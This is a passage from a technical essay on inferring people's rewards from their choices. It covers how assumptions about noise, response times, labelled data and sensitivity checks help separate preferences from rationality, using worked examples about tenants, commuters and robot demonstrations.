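A feature also remains hidden if the analyst omits it from everyone's reward. Suppose a second tenant cares equally about distance and quiet, like the first, but has a β of 1 instead of 2. With a distance-only reward, the analyst estimates β at 1.05 for the first tenant and 0.80 for the second. Both tenants then appear to share that reward and choose carelessly, and the analyst misses that they want quiet.

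The assumption that people share a reward but differ in their noise can also be backwards. If two people want different things but have the same pattern of noise, the noise is what they share, and the analyst would report it as their reward. Laboratory experiments mostly avoid this problem because the experimenter sets the payoffs. Outside the laboratory, an analyst needs another reason to think people share a reward.

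### Staying close to optimal planning

Assuming that people are nearly optimal rules out planners that reverse or recode the reward. In the experiments on simulated people, initializing the planner near the optimum was enough to make the inferred rewards usable.

The one-in-ten example shows how exact the requirement may need to be. Under the correct reward, the person loses 0.1 points per decision through mistakes. Her implied loss is 0.18 under the analyst's wrong reward and 0.9 under a completely reversed reward. Suppose the analyst accepts only rewards that imply a loss below some limit. A limit of 0.5 excludes the reversed reward but keeps the one that is wrong in a tenth of decisions. A limit of 0.15 excludes both, but a limit of 0.05 also excludes the correct reward. The analyst would need to know in advance, to within a few hundredths of a point, how much the person loses through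 mistakes.

A limit on losses also needs a fixed reward scale. If every outcome is worth 0, nobody can lose anything, so all behaviour is optimal. Shrinking any other reward has a similar effect because it shrinks the losses too.

When people make large systematic mistakes, this restriction makes their mistakes look like preferences. For example, Alice's six days of procrastination made her seem not to care about her task.

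### A factor that changes only the noise

In economics, an "exclusion restriction" is the assumption that a known factor affects one part of a model and not another. Time pressure, for instance, might make a person less careful without changing what she wants. Comparing her behaviour with and without time pressure could then help separate her reward from her habits.

Suppose a commuter regularly chooses a route and a café. For each choice, her log-odds of picking her usual option are β times its advantage plus a term for habit. Her usual route is worth two points more than the alternative, and habit adds nothing to the log-odds. Her usual café is worth one point more than the alternative, and habit adds 1 to the log-odds. Time pressure cuts her β from 1 to 0.5.

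| Choice | Unhurried | Hurried | Fall in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual route | 88% | 73% | 1.0 |
| Usual café | 88% | 82% | 0.5 |

Her unhurried choices alone suggest that she values the two equally. But hurrying affects only the part of the log-odds that comes from the reward, so the falls in the log-odds when she hurries show that the route matters twice as much.

A reward that values them equally now fits worse, even with free habit terms and a separate β for each condition. The difference is only about 0.001 nats per choice, so an analyst would need nearly 4,000 choices, divided equally among the four combinations, to have a good chance of detecting it.

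If time pressure also changes the reward, the method can be badly misleading. Suppose hurrying doubles the route's advantage, because minutes matter more when she is late, and also halves β. Her log-odds don't change, so the analyst concludes that she doesn't care about the route. Pressure may also shorten people's planning, as in the experiments that Kim and colleagues cite.

The reverse assumption, that a factor changes the payoffs but not the noise, may be easier to defend. Haile and colleagues suggest varying only the opponent's payoffs. The opponent then plays differently, which changes the expected value of the player's own actions, but the player has less reason to become more or less careful.

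The card-matching experiment gives this idea limited support. Only the row player's payoffs differed across the four games, so for column players only their opponents' behavior changed. In the pooled data, only row players violated cyclic monotonicity. But when Melo and colleagues tested the 96 participants individually, they rejected the model for 20 based on their choices as row players and for 18 based on their choices as column players, so the difference may not hold for individuals.

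### Fixed units and limits on β

Fixing the units of the reward stops an analyst from trading its overall scale against β, but if β(s) is unrestricted, she can still make that trade separately in each state. If she also limits β(s), she can infer something about how strongly a person prefers an option from how often they choose it.

Suppose the commuter's β can differ between the two tolls but must lie between 0.25 and 1 per euro, which is within a factor of two of its true value. Her choices at €1 then imply that ten minutes are worth between €3 and €9, and her choices at €10 imply a value of at most €7.50. Together, these bounds narrow the range from €1–€10 to €3–€7.50.

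The lower limit on β(s) matters most when a reward ranks options wrongly, because the model then fits best by assuming random choice. In the one-in-ten example, a minimum β(s) of 1 raises the wrong reward's disadvantage from 0.037 to 0.089 nats per choice.

Limits on β have to be fairly narrow to be useful. The range of 0.01 to 100 in the robot-arm experiments, for example, is wide enough to explain almost any demonstration that fits badly. But limits that are too narrow also cause errors. If a person is exhausted and her β falls to 0.2, an analyst who assumes it is at least 1 will underestimate the strength of her preferences at least fivefold. The choice of units can also fail. If the analyst fixes the weight on minutes at 1 and the person barely cares about minutes, every other weight has to be enormous, or β has to fall below its lower limit.

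Some of these restrictions work only in combination. A shared reward needs limits on each person's noise, and near-optimal planning needs fixed units.

| Restriction | Trade it blocks | Trade it leaves open | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better actions are more likely | Explaining a reversed ranking as a preference for worse options | Wrong sizes of preference; wrong rankings explained as random choice | Options whose value varies a lot look better than they are |
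| One noise model for all situations | Adjusting the noise wherever the reward fails | A general fall in β that hides a missing feature | Real changes in care or stakes look like changes in preference |
| One reward for several people | Explaining differences in skill as differences in taste | A feature missing from everyone's reward | People want different things |
| Near-optimal planning | Reversing or recoding the reward | Small errors in the reward | Systematic mistakes look like preferences |
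| A factor that changes only the noise | Explaining preferences as habits, or habits as preferences | Any error that the factor affects in the same way as the reward | The factor also changes what people want or how they plan |
| Fixed units and limits on β | Offsetting a tiny reward with a huge β, or a wrong ranking with β = 0 | Errors small enough for β to absorb within its limits | The person's real β lies outside the limits |

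## Data and checks that separate reward from rationality

A false restriction on the rationality model distorts the inferred reward, and a person's choices often aren't enough to tell whether a restriction is false. Other data can sometimes determine the reward or the rationality model separately. An analyst can also check how much a result depends on its assumptions.

### Tasks in which the analyst knows the reward

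Rawat and Rust use tennis serves as an example where an analyst can reasonably treat the reward as known. The server wants to win the game, so her reward is 1 if she wins it and 0 if she loses. At each score, she serves to the receiver's left, right or body. With the reward fixed, her choices give the analyst information about her beliefs, in particular about how each direction affects her chance of winning.

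*Disequilibrium Play in Tennis* (Anderson, Rosen and colleagues, 2025) studies the serve directions of top professionals. It rejects the equilibrium prediction that every way of serving gives the same chance of winning the game. It also computes the best serving strategy, which for most elite servers would win significantly more often than the mix of serves they actually use. If winning the game is all that servers want, the gap must come from false beliefs or some other error.

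Knowing the reward isn't enough to distinguish false beliefs from noise. If a server chooses left over body 73% of the time, her log-odds of choosing left are about 1. She could believe that serving left raises her chance of winning by 10 percentage points and have a β of 10, or believe that it raises her chance by 5 points and have a β of 20. Rawat and Rust note that inferring the beliefs also requires parametric restrictions, meaning a formula with few parameters for how the beliefs vary.

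The reward that the analyst treats as known may also be wrong. A server protecting a sore shoulder for the next match has a goal that the 1-or-0 reward omits, so the analyst would mistake her restraint for a false belief.

To use the result in another task, the analyst has to assume that the part of the rationality model she carries over stays the same. Beliefs about serves won't help her interpret the player's choice of route to the stadium. A β might carry over, but it is measured per unit of reward. She can apply a β of 10 per game won to minutes saved only if she knows how many minutes a game is worth to the player, and that is part of the reward she wants to infer.

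Partial knowledge of the reward can be enough to estimate people's expertise. *Supervised Reward Inference* cites a driving study that did this using only the knowledge that hitting obstacles is undesirable.

### Behaviour with reward labels

*Supervised Reward Inference* uses known rewards without building a planner. Its training data consist of many tasks, each with recordings of behaviour and a set of states labelled with their true rewards. One neural network condenses the recordings into a short numerical description of the task. A second network takes that description and a state, and predicts the state's reward. Training minimises the squared error of the predictions.

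With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the prediction approaches the average reward for such behaviour in training. If a gesture meant "left shelf" in 80% of the training tasks and "right shelf" in the rest, and the correct shelf was worth 1 point, the predicted reward is 0.8 for the left shelf and 0.2 for the right. The proof assumes that new behaviour comes from the same distribution as the training behaviour, and that the labelled states cover every state that matters.

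The main experiments used a simulated robot arm. In one, the demonstrations showed the arm reaching towards where an object should go, but not picking anything up. Policies trained on the inferred rewards closed 82% of the initial distance to the goal, compared with 90% for policies trained on the true rewards. Three standard imitation methods made no progress.

The method could also handle demonstrations aimed at a systematically wrong place, as long as the right place could be inferred from it. These consistent errors did less damage than random noise. Behaviour alone can't distinguish a person who always aims at the mirror image of her goal from one who wants the mirror image, but the network can learn the reversal from labels. For all twelve simulated people in the 2019 gridworld benchmark, the method matched or beat the algorithm that learns a planner from known rewards.

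These results required many labels. The table shows the share of the distance closed when the demonstrations circled a wrong position.

| Training tasks | Labelled states per task | Reaching a point | Picking up and placing an object |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,280 | 10,000 | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| 1,280 | 100 | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| 80 | 10,000 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| 80 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| True reward | – | 0.96 | 0.90 |

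When the labelled states did not cover regions that a policy might explore, the method sometimes inferred rewards that a policy could exploit by doing something useless.

All the labels came from a simulator, so they were correct by definition. For real people, someone has to supply the labels, and the network will learn any mistake in them as part of the reward. If an analyst labels flats by distance alone, the network will learn to predict distance from tenants' choices. It will do well on held-out labels because they also ignore quiet.

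### How long a choice takes

Hard choices usually take longer than easy ones, so response times carry information about how strongly a person prefers an option. The usual way to extract it is the drift-diffusion model, which *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) describes as the dominant model of choice and response time in psychology and neuroscience. A person comparing two options accumulates noisy evidence. The running total starts at 0 and drifts at speed v, the difference in value between the options. She takes the first option when the total reaches +a and the second when it reaches −a. With noise of a standard size,

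log-odds of the first option = 2av,

average choice / average time = v/a,

where a choice counts as +1 for the first option and −1 for the second.

The first equation is the Boltzmann rule with β = 2a, because a person who waits for more evidence chooses more reliably. Choices alone determine only the product of a and v, so higher rationality can offset a smaller difference in reward, as usual. Response times add the ratio of a to v, and the product and ratio together determine both values. Someone who takes the better option 73% of the time may have a strong preference and little patience (v = 1, a = 0.5) or a weak preference and a lot of patience (v = 0.25, a = 2). If time is in seconds, the first person takes 0.23 seconds to decide on average and the second takes 3.7.

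Response times could also have alerted the tenant's analyst, who has no record of noise levels, to the missing feature. The tenant's β is 2, so her boundaries are at +1 and −1. When one flat is both nearer and quieter, she takes 0.48 seconds on average and almost always picks it. When the features conflict, she takes 1 second on average and picks each flat half the time. If all combinations are equally common, the analyst sees an average of 0.66 seconds when she picks the nearer flat and 0.98 seconds when she picks the farther one. A careless tenant who cared only about distance would take equally long on average in both cases, because in this model the average time doesn't depend on which boundary the total reaches. But the pattern doesn't prove that a feature is missing, since a tenant whose attention wanders would also make her worst choices slowly.

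The calculation assumes that drift speed is proportional to the difference in value, by the same factor in every choice. If tiredness halves that factor, the analyst will infer a difference in value half its true size.

Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021), in *Time Will Tell*, need a much weaker link. They allow any noise distribution with a mean of zero, and assume that people choose faster when the momentary difference in value, including noise, is larger. An analyst can then conclude that a person prefers A to B if, for every time limit, she has picked A within the limit at least as often as B. She picks A within a given limit only when its momentary advantage exceeds some threshold. If this happens at least as often as the reverse at every threshold, A's average momentary advantage can't be negative. Because the noise averages zero, this average equals the underlying difference in value.

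The condition guards against the skewed noise that let a quantal response equilibrium fit any behaviour. In that example, a person took the worse of two options 90% of the time because a shock usually put it 1 point ahead, while the better option was 19 points ahead in the other 10%. Her choices of the better option would be the fastest, so that option leads at short time limits and the worse one leads at long limits. The condition therefore fails in both directions, and the analyst does not wrongly conclude from the 90% that she prefers the worse option.

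Alós-Ferrer and colleagues show that if the analyst further assumes symmetric noise, they can infer preferences between options that the person never compared. If the noise is also the same for every pair, the analyst can predict how often the person would choose each option in such a pair.

Researchers who train AI systems on people's comparisons have started to use response times. *ResponseRank* (2025) treats response time as a proxy for strength of preference. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) builds a training objective in which small errors in the estimated response-time model don't bias the reward. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proves that a model given only a new person's choices can't always adapt to that person's reward, and that adding response times removes this limitation.

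That last result sets a at ½ for everyone, which amounts to giving everyone the same β. If a more careful person's a is 1, an analyst using her choices alone will estimate her preferences to be twice as strong as they are, while one using the ratio of choice to time will estimate them to be half as strong. An analyst who computed both would at least see from the disagreement that something was wrong.

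Reading time can also distort the results. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* mentions an extended model that includes the time people need to process the options. If someone reads for three seconds and decides in one, an analyst who doesn't subtract the reading time will calculate a ratio that is a quarter of the correct one. Protection against small errors won't cover an error that large. Longer texts will also look like harder choices.

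### Several kinds of feedback

A person may be clumsy at guiding a robot arm but reliable at choosing between two videos of it. An analyst with both kinds of feedback should therefore give each its own β, which can be estimated from tasks where the reward is known. *Supervised Reward Inference* cites Ghosal and colleagues (2023) among the researchers who have estimated parameters such as β from people's demonstrations in such tasks.

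The β values determine how much each kind of evidence counts when the two conflict. Suppose an analyst knows that one of two ways to carry a cup is better by one point of reward, but not which one, and the person's β is 0.5 for demonstrations and 3 for comparisons. One comparison multiplies the odds by e³, or about 20, while one demonstration multiplies them by about 1.6, so it takes six demonstrations to offset one comparison. If the analyst assumes the same β for both, a single clumsy demonstration offsets a comparison.

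The link to strength of preference here is the assumption that the same reward underlies every kind of feedback. The analyst can partly test this by learning a separate β for each kind and checking whether the weights point in the same direction. If demonstrations give weights of 2 for keeping the mug upright and 1 for avoiding a laptop, while comparisons give 2 and 4, no choice of β can reconcile them, so either the reward or one of the rationality models is wrong. But the weights may agree and still be wrong if the models for both kinds of feedback omit the same feature and it varies with the known features in the same way in both.

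### Asking about one feature at a time

A robot can also try to change a person's rationality by telling her what to pay attention to. In Merker and colleagues' model, where every feature has its own β, the robot looks for features that vary a lot across demonstrations. It compares each feature's variance with the variance simulated people produce when they attend to that feature and when they ignore it. When it asks for new demonstrations of a doubtful feature, it assumes a high β for that feature and a low β for the others.

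Merker and colleagues tested the request with 12 people, after telling them that four features mattered. When the robot named the neglected feature, the new demonstrations improved the learned reward's score by an average of 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1. The score fell by 0.018 when the robot gave no guidance, and by 0.016 when it only acted out what it had learned so far.

Much of that gain depends on the assumed β values. With equal weights on all features, the demonstrations from people who had heard the explanation lowered the score by 0.017. With the high and low values applied in all three conditions, the conditions no longer differed significantly. Participants mostly reported concentrating on the named feature, which supports the assumption. But they all knew the feature mattered, so the study doesn't show whether the method can detect indifference to it.

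In a follow-up, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot shows two possible movements and asks which is better. It first discards what the demonstrations implied about the neglected features and assumes that irrelevant features have almost no weight. In simulations, this raised the reward score by an average of 13% over a standard method after five questions. If the robot also explains which feature it is unsure about, it sets β to 0 for all other features when it interprets the answer.

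The assumption is convenient but strong. If the first movement stays farther from the laptop and the second keeps the mug more upright, a person who has heard that the robot is unsure about the laptop may still choose the second, because a spill would be worse. With the mug's β at 0, the robot would then wrongly learn that she likes the mug near the laptop.

Even if people follow the instruction exactly, their answers carry no information about how to balance the named feature against the rest. In simulations with one neglected feature, the score peaked after a few explained questions and then declined. In a study with 12 people, however, both the adjusted starting point and the explanation improved the learned reward after ten questions (p < 0.001 for each). The researchers had given the robot the correct list of neglected features, though, and one participant wasn't sure how much to prioritise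 the named feature over the others.

### Refitting with more freedom

An analyst who can't collect new data can still find out how much of her answer comes from the rationality model. The simplest procedure has three steps:

1. Fix the units of the reward, then list rationality models from strict to free, such as a fixed β, one learned β, a non-negative β(s) and a learned bias.
2. Fit the reward and the rationality model together at each level, from several starting points.
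3. Beside each score, report the range of rewards that fit about equally well, expressed as a trade-off or a decision that matters.

For the commuter who faces tolls of €1 and €10, every level fits perfectly, so the score alone would not show how much the value of ten minutes depends on the model. That value is exactly €5 with one shared β, but it can be anywhere between €1 and €10 with a non-negative β(s). A wide range isn't always a serious problem, since Rawat and Rust point out that some predictions about new conditions are the same for every reward that fits.

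A reward that doesn't change is weaker evidence than it seems, because it can change only in ways the model allows. The tenant's distance-only reward has a single weight, which is fixed once the units are fixed. The reward will therefore be identical at every level, even though it omits quiet.

The analyst should therefore also hold several candidate rewards fixed and find each one's best score at each level. The table lists these scores for the tenant, with noise levels recorded so that β(s) can depend on them.

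| Candidate reward | β fixed at 2 | One learned β | β(s) at least 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance and quiet | −0.392 | −0.392 | −0.392 |
| Distance only | −0.645 | −0.572 | −0.392 |
| Quiet only | −0.645 | −0.572 | −0.392 |
| Prefers to live far from work | −1.609 | −0.693 | −0.693 |

The correct reward scores best under the strict rationality models but ties with both one-feature rewards under the most flexible. Only the last candidate fits poorly under every model. A score that rises steeply with flexibility suggests that the rationality model is compensating for something, but it doesn't show whether the reward is wrong or the rationality model was too strict. The comparison also can't identify a reward that isn't among the candidates. If the nearer flat were always the quieter one, the first three candidates would tie even with a single learned β.

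### Reading the fitted noise

If β varies by state, its fitted values show where the reward fits poorly. The analyst can sort the states by β(s) and look for what the states at either end have in common, including recorded variables she left out of the reward. For the tenant, β(s) is 0 whenever the nearer flat is noisy and 4 whenever it is quiet. Adding quiet to the reward brings β(s) to 2 everywhere. If a pattern disappears when one feature is added to the reward, that is good evidence that the feature belongs there, although street noise could really be distracting the tenant and changing her β.

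Another check is to look for consistent choices in states where β(s) is 0, because they suggest that the reward ranks the options in the wrong order.

Both inspections need a lot of data. If a person takes the better option 73% of the time in every state and the analyst observes ten choices in each state, about one state in ten will have a fitted β of 0 by chance. The first inspection works only for features the analyst recorded.

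### Borrowing β from another setting

For this check, the analyst estimates β in a setting where she trusts the reward, then holds it fixed in one where she doesn't. She then refits β in the second setting and sees how much the fit improves. In a new building where all flats are equally quiet, the tenant's choices depend only on distance, and the estimate of the tenant's β is 2. In the ordinary market, the distance-only reward scores −0.645 with β fixed at 2 and −0.572 when the analyst refits it. About 54 choices would usually be enough to detect the difference.

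The comparison shows that the settings differ in some way, possibly in the tenant's concentration. It does not reveal a fault that both settings share. An analyst who estimated β in another ordinary market would also have got 1.05, and the estimate would have transferred perfectly despite the fault.

Correlation between features can make the check fail even when the first setting is sound. In a market where the nearer flat is also the quieter one 79% of the time, the fitted β for the distance-only reward is exactly 2. This equals the borrowed value, so freeing β does not improve the fit.

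### Showing people the plan

Another test is to discard the fitted rationality model, give the inferred reward to a standard optimal planner, and ask people what they think of the resulting plan. This can catch a reward that works only with its own planner, as in the gridworld experiment where the best predictions came with useless rewards. It also catches omissions, because an optimal planner doesn't account for features missing from the reward. With a minutes-only reward, the plan has the commuter take the motorway every day, and she will object as soon as she sees the route for a school morning.

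She won't object to a plan for the school holidays. The analyst has to choose situations in which a missing feature could matter, because people may not notice it in a random selection. In Merker and colleagues' simulations, the robot's movements sometimes scored well on a feature that the demonstrations had neglected, because the other features led to the same movement.

Judges are also better at noticing that something is wrong than at finding the cause. Participants who watched the robot act on its learned reward often named the wrong feature as the neglected one. Judges also need to see bad plans. Merker and colleagues used simulated movements in their follow-up because a safety filter on a real arm would have blocked unacceptable behaviour. A judgement is also a choice, so interpreting it requires another assumption about rationality, though usually a mild one.

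### Deleting a feature on purpose

The last check tests the analyst's whole method. She simulates people whose reward contains every feature she knows about, places them in the situations from her real data, and hides one feature from the analysis. If her method doesn't detect the omission, she has no reason to expect it to detect a feature missing from her analysis of the real data. She repeats this for each feature, and runs the analysis with nothing hidden to count false alarms.

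For the tenant, the outcome depends almost entirely on the market. In the table, the analyst hides the quiet feature and raises an alarm if the fitted β is below 1.5. The last column is the difference in log-likelihood per choice relative to the correct reward, which she can compute only because she simulated the data.

| Nearer flat is also quieter | Fitted β | Alarm | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
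| 50% of the time | 1.05 | Yes | 0.180 |
| 79% | 2.00 | No | 0.149 |
| 90% | 2.65 | No | 0.093 |
| 100% | 4.00 | No | 0 |

The check doesn't flag a problem in the two middle rows, although the reward fits much worse than the correct one would. A better check, such as one that uses response times, might detect the difference. In the bottom row there is no difference to detect, because both rewards predict every choice equally well.

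Passing this test is only mildly reassuring. The simulated people follow a rationality model that the analyst wrote, and real people will deviate from it in ways that may hide a missing feature or look like one. She can also delete only features she has thought of, and one she forgot may be harder to detect because it correlates more closely with a known feature than any of the deleted ones did.

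If two rewards tie on all the existing data, the analyst needs a situation in which their predictions differ. She can use a computer to search for situations that separate the candidates that tied when she held each reward fixed. For example, she could offer the tenant a choice between two flats that are equally near work but not equally quiet. About nine such choices would, on average, favour the correct reward by 20 to 1. But she can set up this comparison only if someone has suggested that noise might matter.
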